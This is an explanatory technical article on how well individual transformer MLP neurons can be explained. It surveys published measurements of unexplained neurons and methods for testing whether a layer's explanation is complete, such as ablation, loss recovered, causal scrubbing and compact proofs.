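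*Neurons Speak in Ranges* divides a neuron's activations by strength, assigning a range to each concept, such as business news. The range runs from μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activations on text about that concept. It covers nearly 99% of these activations if they follow a normal distribution. The experiments use the coordinates of a layer's output rather than MLP neurons, so they don't directly show that the activations of MLP neurons can be divided this way.

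To test the ranges, the team tried to make models worse at recognising one topic without affecting the others. They set the coordinates most active for that topic to zero, either always or only when the activation fell within the topic's range. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for AG-News (four kinds of news) and DBPedia (14 kinds of encyclopedia article).

| Model and texts | Target topic, whole coordinate | Target topic, range only | Other topics, whole coordinate | Other topics, range only |
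|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DBPedia | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

Using ranges reduced accuracy on the target topic almost as much and reduced accuracy on the other topics less, especially in GPT-2. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. But Llama's accuracy on the other topics still fell by about half or more, so the ranges must overlap a great deal.

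The examples also don't divide neatly by topic. For one Llama coordinate associated with science and technology, texts near the middle of the range were about microchips. Texts near the top mixed technology with business, and texts near the bottom mixed it with sport and world news. A researcher who read only the strongest examples would have missed the microchip texts, which were the clearest group.

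### Neurons with a gate

The gated neurons in Llama and many other recent models are harder to explain. Write g for the dot product of the residual stream with the gate's input vector and u for its dot product with the neuron's other input vector. The neuron's activation is then

a = Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. It is close to g when g is large and positive, and slightly negative when g is negative, but never below about −0.28. The activation can therefore be positive or negative, and each sign can arise in two ways. The table shows the activation when g is 2 or −2 and u is 3 or −3. It also shows what Gerstner and Schütze found for the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

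| g | u | Activation | Effect on the output vector's direction | Pattern for the "again" neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.3 | Adds strongly | None obvious |
| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | Subtracts strongly | Next word is often an adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 | Subtracts weakly | None obvious |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 | Adds weakly | "again" is often a plausible next word |

Each row may need its own description, and the sign of the activation determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses its output. A list of the strongest positive activations would usually come entirely from the first row. For the "again" neuron, activations reached 3.48 in the first row and −5.12 in the second, but never exceeded 1.58 in the last row, where the readable pattern appeared. Gerstner and Schütze found that pattern only because they collected the strongest examples separately for each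 combination.

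## What fraction of neurons remains unexplained?

The claim that 30% of a layer is unexplained can mean either that 30% of the neurons have no adequate explanation or that the explanations miss 30% of what a typical neuron responds to. These two numbers can be very different for the same layer. If researchers find a pattern for every neuron, but each pattern accounts for only a tenth of that neuron's activations, then every neuron has an explanation but 90% of the activations are still unexplained.

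### Neurons that make sense at a glance

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues estimated how many neurons a person can make sense of after a quick look. For each neuron, a researcher read about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation. The researcher had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

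One study took 60 random neurons from each of five ordinary transformers, which had 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and tested whether a person could quickly find an explanation for each neuron. About 35% of neurons passed in the models with up to 40 layers, and 33% passed in the largest, which has about 50 billion parameters. So roughly two thirds of the neurons failed the test, whatever the size of the model.

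The result varied by annotator. Two of the three passed about 40% of the ordinary neurons, while the third passed only about 20%. From the team's later discussion, the third annotator seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

In such a quick test, a reader may overlook a simple rule or accept a wrong one. The passages also included few counterexamples, so a neuron that fires on only some phrases about music could be mistaken for one that fires on music in general. The team had hoped that neurons with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but in a note added after publication, they wrote that later experiments had made them more pessimistic.

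### How SoLU makes neurons readable and hides features

The same study included neurons from models that the team had designed to be easier to read, and the annotators did not know which neurons were which. These models replace GELU with a function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. GELU is close to multiplying a neuron's input by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function of that same input. SoLU uses a softmax over the whole layer instead. With z for the vector of inputs to the layer's neurons, the activation of neuron i is

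SoLU(z)ᵢ = zᵢ · exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Each activation now depends on the inputs to all the other neurons, and large inputs suppress small ones. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread across many neurons shrinks. This pushes training toward aligning features with neurons.

About 60% of SoLU neurons passed the test in the models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% of ordinary neurons. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, or 25 neurons and 20, a difference that could easily arise by chance. One explanation the team offers is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes.

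With SoLU alone, the models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a layer normalization after SoLU removed this loss in performance. This step subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so it enlarges a vector whose entries are all small.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. Feature A gives one of them an input of 4, and feature B gives each of four others an input of 2. The other three are idle, with an input of 0. The last column shows how far the active neurons are above the idle ones after normalization.

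| Active features | Activations after SoLU | Height above idle neurons after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.44 on each of four neurons | 2.0 on each |
| A and B | 2.5 for A, 0.17 for B | 3.1 for A, 0.2 for B |

The annotators looked at the activations before normalization, where B never rises above 0.44 and looks like noise. But the rest of the model receives the normalized values, in which B is two thirds as strong as A when B appears alone. B nearly vanishes only when A is also active.

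Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models use this route. They compared text examples at many levels of activation, before and after normalization. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the neuron's apparent feature after normalization, especially at weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", and found the same pattern. This check was informal and unblinded, though the team considered the effect too large to be an illusion.

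The models' performance recovered once small activations could have an effect again, which also fits this account. The team calls this circumstantial evidence for superposition. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models, so SoLU may not account for the whole increase.

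Some features probably became harder to find because they moved into weak activations, so the rise from 35% to 60% doesn't mean the unexplained part of the layer shrank from 65% to 40%. Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many neurons in early layers, where they had made almost no progress with ordinary models. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

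Other changes to the architecture can affect the fraction of neurons left unexplained. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that neurons in these models are significantly less polysemantic than those in ordinary ones, so a percentage measured in one architecture is a poor guide to the percentage in another.

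### Scoring the whole activation spectrum

In their study of the one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to each neuron's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled text evenly from all of them, to avoid relying on the strongest activations. An annotator from the team then judged whether each interval fitted an overall explanation. The rubric covered the annotator's confidence, how specific the explanation was, and whether it matched both the activations and the tokens that the neuron promotes.

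The annotator scored 412 intervals from a mixture of 162 neurons and features learned by a sparse autoencoder, without knowing which were which. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it.

At least half of the sampled neurons therefore had no explanation. The median doesn't show how many of the others had a good one. Anywhere from almost none to nearly half of the neurons could have scored above 8, so the result is compatible with the 35% that passed the quicker test, but also with a much lower figure.

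Sampling evenly across intervals still underrepresents weak activations relative to their frequency, though it includes far more of them than a list of top examples does. If a neuron has 10,000 activations in its lowest interval and 10 in its highest, both intervals get the same weight.

The team also ran an automated test in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each neuron from the neuron's activations, then used the explanation to predict whether the neuron would promote particular next tokens. Claude was right 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing, so its explanations were of little help in predicting the neurons' output.

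### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write and test explanations, so they could cover all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL instead of a sample. They scored each explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. The average score was only 0.151, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

If the predictions are rescaled to fit the real activations as closely as possible, the share of the variance they account for is the square of the correlation score. A score of 0.15 corresponds to about 2% of the variance, and a score of about 0.71 to half of it.

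Very few neurons reached that level. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of notes for a university class, that a score of 0.718 was higher than those of roughly 98.5% of neurons. If that proportion holds for the whole model, the remaining 1.5% is about 4,600 neurons. OpenAI counted just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, with scores of at least 0.8.

These figures measure how well one method worked, so they don't show that the other neurons are impossible to explain. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. The method worked worse on larger models, so the percentage of neurons it explains well might be higher for GPT-2 Small.

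The figures may also overstate how much has been explained. Explanations that scored at least 0.8 did much worse when Huang and colleagues tested them on new sentences, so some of the best-scoring 0.3% of neurons probably lack an adequate explanation too.

### Better scores for a larger model

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, later described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons have gates and can have negative activations, so each needed one description for its strongest positive activations and another for its strongest negative ones. A version of GPT-4o mini that the team trained for the task wrote 25 candidates for each description, and a simulator selected the best. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

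On 100 random neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61. Those written by a human expert, who spent an average of 3.6 minutes on each neuron, averaged 0.55. Both scores are far above the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL, but this doesn't show that Llama's neurons are easier to understand, because the team had trained the simulator on similar descriptions paired with the activations of neurons in the same model. When the simulator was a larger Llama model without this training, the selected descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34.

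Changing the simulator lowered the share of variance that a typical description seemed to explain from about 37% to about 14%. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. Most of the test excerpts strongly activated the neuron, so the scores don't cover its full range of activations.

Trying several descriptions of a neuron helps. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five candidates, including "tokens with specific capitalized letters" and terms from official documentation, scored between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. With only one attempt, this neuron would probably have counted as unexplained. However, the benefit of adding candidates shrinks quickly as their number grows.

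Average scores fell from the first layers to the eleventh and then rose. In several layers, the scores formed two separate groups, perhaps because some neurons in these layers are easy to describe and others are not.

### What the patterns of a single neuron leave out

Geva and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's behaviour remains unexplained after people have listed all the patterns they can find. They chose ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 neurons, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. Each piece ran from the start of a sentence to the token where the neuron fired.

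For each neuron, graduate students in language processing listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of the 25 texts and marked which texts fitted it. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 20–35% of the texts fitted no pattern.

Every one of these neurons had at least one recognisable pattern, so none counts as unexplained if one pattern is enough. Many would fail the SoLU study's test, which requires a single rule to cover 80% of the strongest activations, because all the patterns together usually covered less than that.

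The annotations for one neuron in the fifth layer show what the numbers mean in practice:

| Pattern | Texts out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Ends with the word "press" | 21 |
| Concerns the press or news | 4 (3 of which also end with "press") |
| Neither | 3 |

The neuron has two patterns, but they overlap, so an average of 3.6 patterns doesn't mean a typical neuron responds to 3.6 unrelated features. The 21 texts include newspapers, a wrestling move and people pressing buttons, so this neuron mostly detects a word in all its senses. Two of the three leftover texts end with "switched". That may be a second trigger, but the rules required three examples.

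The 20–35% figure also applies to only a tiny part of each neuron's activity. In this model, between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer are active at a typical token, and the training text has more than 100 million tokens. An average neuron therefore fires at least ten million times, and the annotators read 25 of those cases. The uncovered share is probably much larger among weaker activations, where other studies have found more text that doesn't fit a neuron's main pattern.

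The standard for a pattern was also low, since only three of 25 texts had to match. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in their study of BERT that annotators can find patterns even along random directions.

### Lists of triggers instead of descriptions

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, replaced the human annotators with a program and applied it to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer SoLU model. For each neuron, they took the 20 training excerpts that activated it most, gave the program ten and tested its results on the other ten.

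The program works in four steps:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation in an excerpt and adds the tokens before it, one at a time, until the activation reaches at least half of its value in the full text. It discards everything earlier.
2. It replaces each remaining token with a blank to see which ones the neuron needs.
3. It swaps the important tokens for others that a small language model considers plausible, and keeps the new versions that still strongly activate the neuron.
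4. It combines the results into a graph of token sequences that should make the neuron fire.

Foote and colleagues then compared the graph's predictions with the neuron's real activations on the test excerpts. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation was above half its maximum.

| Layer | Real firings that the graph predicted | Predicted firings that were real | F1 score | F1 score from single tokens alone |
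|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 67% | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 75% | 56% | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 71% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 66% | 39% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 68% | 38% | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs missed 16% of strong activations in the first layer and about a third in the last two. False alarms were the bigger problem. In the last layer, more than 60% of the predicted firings didn't happen.

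The last column comes from a simple table of the tokens that activated the neuron in the ten training excerpts. The table caught more of the real firings than the graphs did, but it produced many more false alarms because it ignored context. Naming the tokens that a neuron responds to is therefore much easier than specifying when it responds to them. Neurons in later layers are harder to explain because they tend to respond to abstract concepts. Many different tokens can express such a concept, and ten excerpts contain only some of them.

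A graph can also show that a neuron is polysemantic. One neuron's graph had three unconnected parts, which contained a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase. But to explain a neuron in ordinary terms, a person still has to work out what the listed token sequences have in common.

Foote and colleagues chose a SoLU model because its neurons are easier to interpret, and they expect ordinary neurons to be harder to capture. Their threshold also excludes weak activations, which seem to carry some of a SoLU model's features.

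### Why the figures differ so much

Reported fractions vary partly because researchers set different score thresholds. For GPT-2 XL, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.718 raises the share of explained neurons from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though the explanations are the same. The share also depends on how much effort researchers put into finding explanations, as the neuron with five candidate descriptions shows.

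Dead neurons, which never fire, can change the figure even more. In some layers of the OPT model with 66 billion parameters, they make up more than 70% of neurons. If researchers found good explanations for half of the active neurons in a layer where 70% were dead, they could report that they had explained 15% of all neurons, 50% of active ones, or 85% of all neurons if they counted "never fires" as an explanation. When Abedsoltan and colleagues measured specialised neurons in their artificial task, they left inactive neurons out of the total, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those for GPT-2 XL.

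All these counts also weight every neuron equally. If Nandan and colleagues are right that about 6% of GPT-2 Small's neurons matter far more to its predictions than all the rest together, explaining those 6% would be worth more than explaining the other 94%. A single behaviour can depend on even fewer neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

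Weighting neurons by importance would not solve the problem of weak activations. Choi and colleagues noticed that a neuron sometimes strongly influences a Llama output even when its activation is well below the range its description covers. The neuron would count as both important and explained, even though the description might not apply in that case.

Recent studies, including the one by Liu and colleagues, often report average scores or comparisons, which can't be converted into a share of explained neurons. Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are nearly as interpretable as the features of sparse autoencoders. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) takes the more pessimistic view that individual neurons typically don't correspond to clean concepts.

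In Korznikov and colleagues' test of an ordinary TinyStories model, neuron descriptions worked only slightly better than guessing. *Darkness Visible* (2026) assigns specific roles to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer, or just under 1%.

The table lists the main measurements. The first five rows concern the share of neurons without an adequate explanation. The Llama row gives average scores instead, and the last two rows concern the share of a neuron's activity that its listed patterns miss.

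| Study | Model | Sample | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Ordinary transformers, 1–40 layers | 240 neurons | One rule explains 80% of the strongest activations, found in 1–2 minutes | About 65% of neurons fail |
| Elhage and colleagues | SoLU transformers, 1–40 layers | 240 neurons | Same | About 40% fail |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Some of 162 neurons and learned features | Rubric applied across the activation spectrum | Median neuron scores 0, so at least half have no explanation |
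| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Score above 0.718, or just over half the variance | About 98.5% fail |
| OpenAI, same data | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | Score of at least 0.8 | About 99.7% fail |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 of 458,752 described neurons | Average score, no pass mark | 0.61 with a trained simulator, 0.38 with an untrained one |
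| Geva and colleagues | 16-layer Wikipedia model | 160 neurons | Top 25 texts that fit no listed pattern | 20–35% of texts |
| Foote and colleagues | Six-layer SoLU model | All 18,432 neurons | Strong activations in top excerpts that the graph misses | 16–34% of activations, depending on the layer |

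## How can one check that the explanation of a whole layer is complete?

### Why an exact sum proves nothing

Checking that the parts of an explanation add up to the layer's output does not show that the explanation is complete. The output is the sum Σᵢ aᵢ(x) wᵢ + c, so the total is the same however the neurons are grouped, whether by meaning or by odd and even number.

*Darkness Visible* splits GPT-2 Small's last MLP layer into three small groups of neurons with named roles and a fourth group for everything else. Added together, the four groups' outputs match the layer's real output to within 0.00006 in every coordinate. This confirms that the code is correct, but nearly all of the neurons are in the fourth group and are still unexplained.

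The groups' effects on the model's predictions aren't additive. Ablating the three small groups separately changed perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%, which sum to +1.2%. Ablating them together raised it by 2.1%.

Other exact accounts are just as unhelpful. Once we know which neurons in a ReLU layer are on, the layer's output is a linear function of its input, so a list of every on/off pattern with its function would describe the layer exactly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) counted these patterns in the first layer of a small transformer, which has 256 neurons. It found 67,313 distinct patterns in 220,738 samples, or about one for every three samples.

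### What is left over within each neuron

A better check starts by listing the features that each neuron supposedly responds to. For each neuron, we then collect new texts that activate it, sampling evenly from weak to strong activations, and label each text with a feature on the list or "none of these". The texts labeled "none of these" are the remainder.

Even sampling underrepresents weak activations, so we then have to correct for it. In this invented example, the neuron's activations fall into three ranges:

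| Range | Number of activations | Average activation | Share that fits no listed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Medium | 1,000 | 2 | 20% |
| Strong | 100 | 5 | 0% |

A plain average of the last column gives a remainder of 27%. Weighting each range by its number of activations gives 56%. Also weighting each activation by its size, because larger activations add more to the residual stream, gives 45%. Anyone reporting the remainder should state which average they used.

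In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) ran a similar test on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B. They used the model's weights to split one input vector of each neuron into about 50 components, and a language model described each component. For each neuron, they took 100 of the 1,000 texts that activated it most strongly and found the component that best matched each text. A second language model then had to pick that component's description from five descriptions, four of which came from different neurons.

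The judge chose correctly 49–60% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 20% for guessing. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the components cover most of the neurons' top activations. But some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If the judge guessed at random whenever it didn't recognise the right description, it recognised the right one only 36–50% of the time. The judge also couldn't answer "none of these", and the test didn't include weak activations.

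### How much text a rare feature needs

A remainder of zero only covers features that appeared in the sample. If a feature is present on a share p of tokens, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−pN)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a feature at least once, pN must be about 3, where p is the fraction of tokens on which the feature occurs and N is the number of tokens sampled. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens therefore requires a sample of about three million tokens. One example is rarely enough to recognise a pattern, and a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples requires about 6.3 million tokens. Real text requires a larger sample because rare features tend to cluster in a few documents.

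Someone who looks only at text that activates the neuron can still easily miss a rare feature. If the neuron fires on 10% of tokens, a feature that occurs once in a million tokens and always activates it causes only one in 100,000 of the neuron's activations. Someone who reads 100 randomly chosen activations has a 0.1% chance of seeing it.

By the same formula, even if all 300 randomly chosen activations fit the list, as many as 1% of all activations might not.

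Rare features can matter a lot together. If a layer represents 100,000 independent features that each occur once in a million tokens, at least one is present on nearly 10% of tokens. Bricken and colleagues found 292 learned features in their one-layer model that fired less than once in a million examples, but excluded them from their analysis because these features had other unusual properties.

### Running the model on the explanations

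A list of features can cover every text and still be too vague to reproduce what the layer does. To test this, we can calculate each neuron's activation from its explanation alone, put the calculated values in place of the real ones and see how well the model predicts text. The standard measure is

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_replaced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

where the three losses are those of the model with the layer ablated, with the layer replaced by its explained substitute, and with the layer intact. As an invented example, suppose the loss is 3.00 intact, 3.50 ablated and 3.105 replaced. The loss recovered is then (3.50 − 3.105) / (3.50 − 3.00), or 79%.

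The result depends on what "ablated" means. Zero ablation sets every activation to zero, while average ablation sets each neuron to its average activation, so the layer adds the same vector to the stream at every token. Suppose average ablation raises the loss in the example only to 3.30:

| What takes the layer's place | Loss | Recovered, compared with zero ablation | Recovered, compared with average ablation |
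|---|---|---|---|
| Activations calculated from explanations | 3.105 | 79% | 65% |
| Every neuron at its average | 3.30 | 40% | 0% |
| Every neuron at zero | 3.50 | 0% | −67% |

If zero ablation is the baseline, someone who knew only each neuron's average activation could claim to have recovered 40% of the loss without explaining when any neuron fires. Average ablation is therefore the better baseline for judging explanations of what neurons respond to.

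Average ablation has problems too, because the averages may form a combination of activations that never occurs in practice, and the model may handle it badly. A third option is to use the activations from another text chosen at random, which keeps them realistic but removes their connection to the current text. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* defends average ablation by arguing that unrealistic activations should usually harm performance, which makes an explanation look worse rather than better. But this defence applies when researchers ablate the parts they consider unimportant. When average ablation is the baseline for loss recovered, extra harm from unrealistic activations makes the explanation look better.

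### Why the last few per cent can hold most of the features

An explanation can reach 95% loss recovered and still miss most of a layer's features. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features, each equally useful whenever it occurs, and the r-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The most common 8% of features then provide 79% of the layer's benefit. If frequency falls faster, in proportion to 1/r^1.5, about 200 features provide 95% of the benefit, and the other 99.8% provide the remaining 5%.

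Bricken and colleagues also expect a long tail of this kind. In their one-layer model, raising the loss recovered from 79% to 94.5% took 32 times as many learned features. This is one reason they warn against reading the percentage as the share of the layer they understand.

### An attempt to replace a layer with written explanations

A demanding test is to replace neurons' activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the model's output changes. According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues had already done this with single neurons in GPT-2 XL. But errors that are harmless in one neuron can add up when every neuron is replaced at once.

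Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace a whole layer in Pythia-160M. They first trained a wider network to imitate the layer, with 32,768 units of which only 32 are active at any token. They explained these units instead of the layer's neurons because such units are usually easier to describe. A language model wrote an explanation of each unit, and Llama 3 8B used the explanations to predict how strongly each unit would fire at the last token of a text. Testing 10,000 texts took about 327 million predictions.

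Replacing the layer with the imitation raised the loss to that of a Pythia model trained on only a quarter of the data, even with the imitation's real activations. Predicting the activations from the explanations instead gave about the same loss as setting the imitation's output to zero, so the explanations recovered almost nothing.

The main problem was false alarms, which are inactive units that Llama predicted to be active. If Llama had classified 99% of the inactive units correctly, it would still have produced about 330 false alarms per token, ten times the number of units that are really active. It classified only about 80% correctly, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Paulo and Belrose reduced these by rescaling each unit's predictions to match how often and how strongly the unit normally fires, but this also removed many correct predictions. They think calibrating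 the predictions on more text would improve the result.

An ordinary layer of 512 neurons has far fewer chances for false alarms, but its neurons are harder to describe. For any layer, researchers should repeat the test with the explanations shuffled among the neurons. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score needs such a control.

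### Removing the unexplained part, then the explained part

A test that takes less work is to keep the real activations of the explained neurons and ablate the rest. If the loss barely rises, the unexplained neurons contribute little on the test text. The opposite test ablates only the explained neurons, to see whether they do anything important.

| Ablating the unexplained part | Ablating the explained part | Likely meaning |
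|---|---|---|
| Loss barely rises | Loss rises a lot | The explained part does most of the layer's work |
| Loss rises a lot | Loss barely rises | The explanation covers the less important part |
| Loss rises a lot | Loss rises a lot | The model needs both parts |
| Loss barely rises | Loss barely rises | Each part can stand in for the other, or the layer matters little |

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used both tests to check explanations of small parts of specially trained models. In both tests the explained neurons keep their real activations, so a neuron with a completely false description still counts as explained. Only replacement tests whether the descriptions are correct.

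For a polysemantic neuron, it is better to divide the activations into explained and unexplained than to classify the whole neuron. If the explanation lists Korean text and citations, we can keep the neuron's activation when either is present and set it to the neuron's average otherwise. This shows how much the model relies on responses that the list leaves out.

Both tests also need controls. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends comparing the result with ablations of random components, testing on text that was not used to choose the components, and measuring performance on a scale where it can still fall. The paper studied attention heads in GPT-2 Small, but its advice applies equally to neurons.

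### Backups and cancelling errors

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if other components do the same job. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied how a model the size of GPT-2 Small chooses between single and double closing quotation marks. After Somani ablated the two attention heads that seemed responsible, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

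Later components can also respond to the ablation itself. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons provided more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers weakened this signal in steps until it pointed to the wrong answer, rather than just deleting it.

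Fifty-two of the 81 later components that the signal could reach counteracted it. As the signal weakened, they counteracted it less, roughly in proportion, and when it changed enough they began to support the right answer. In Gemma, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 to +3.9. Such a component was already responding to the signal in the intact model, although it looks like a backup that switches on after damage. Ablating the signal also removes the counteracting effect, so the total effect understates how much the signal mattered.

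Ahmad and colleagues also show that setting a neuron to zero removes a different amount of its signal on different prompts. For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. An activation of 4 carries no information about truth, while zero is far below the value for false statements.

Part of this problem doesn't arise in a one-layer transformer, because no later layer can respond to an ablation and the neurons don't read from one another. But two neurons can still promote the same token so strongly that ablating one hardly changes the prediction.

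Errors can also cancel. Suppose one unexplained neuron raises the score of "York" by four points and another lowers it by four points on the same texts. Ablating both leaves the score unchanged, so they appear irrelevant, but they may not cancel on other texts. In a replacement test, the errors from two wrong explanations can cancel in the same way.

Cancellation can happen across tokens too. If ablating the remainder improves the prediction at half of the tokens and worsens it equally at the others, the average loss stays the same. Researchers can detect this by averaging the absolute change in loss at each token. To find cancellation between neurons, they can ablate random halves of the remainder.

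### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns an explanation into a set of activation swaps that should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. If two inputs are equivalent for a component under the explanation, we should be able to replace the component's activation on one input with its activation on the other. If the component is unimportant under the explanation, we should be able to use its activation on any input.

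Suppose a neuron responds to both Korean text and citations, but its explanation covers only Korean. At a Korean token, we replace the neuron's activation with its activation at another random Korean token. A citation doesn't fit the explanation, so there we use the activation at a random token that isn't Korean, which is usually zero. The neuron then stops responding to citations, and the loss rises if that response helped the model predict the next token. If we add citations to the explanation, the replacement comes from another citation, so the neuron still responds.

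Causal scrubbing is a more general form of the replacement test. Replacing each activation with its average over all the inputs that the explanation treats as the same would amount to calculating activations from the explanation, as before. Causal scrubbing instead uses the activation from one of those inputs, picked at random, so the activation is always one that really occurs and nobody has to guess its strength from a description. The method can also test explanations that cover several layers, by starting at the output and making swaps at each earlier step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those that the explanation calls important.

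Redwood Research tested the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Three versions of the explanation recovered 72–88% of the model's performance, and the most detailed version recovered the least. The team also tested a standard explanation of how a two-layer attention-only model continues repeated sequences. This explanation recovered only 35% at first, but 86% after they added several details. In the parentheses test, 0% was defined as the model's loss when the correct answers were shuffled among the inputs, so those percentages aren't comparable with figures for loss recovered after ablation.

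Causal scrubbing can still accept an incomplete explanation. Suppose a neuron makes a useful prediction, and another neuron suppresses it in cases where it would be wrong. If the test text contains only cases where the prediction is right, scrambling the second neuron can improve performance and hide its omission from the explanation. If two features always occur together in the test text, causal scrubbing can't show which one a neuron responds to. Swapping neurons independently can also break up interference between them and make the explanation seem better than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests.

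Even so, few explanations pass this test. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did not fully meet its standard, even though the models had been trained to be easier to understand. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that he thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He said the poor results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

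### Proving that nothing important is missing

All these tests use a sample of text, so they can miss whatever the sample doesn't contain. A proof can cover every possible input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. Its proofs work like an ablation in which everything unexplained takes its most harmful possible value.

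The models receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs, so a computer can try them all, but this quickly becomes impossible for larger models. An explanation makes the proof shorter. In these models, an attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to.

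| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average of 151 models | Calculations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | About 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its parts and check each part exhaustively | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how the parts work | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the explanations are slightly inaccurate and the proof has to assume that their errors combine in the worst way. Suppose each of 512 neurons has an unexplained error of up to 0.01 in the score of some token. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, their total is typically no more than about 0.2. A proof that uses no other information about the errors has to allow for a total of 5.12. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle to scaling up their proofs. Their models have only one attention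 head and no MLP layer, so this work does not test the method on a layer of polysemantic neurons.

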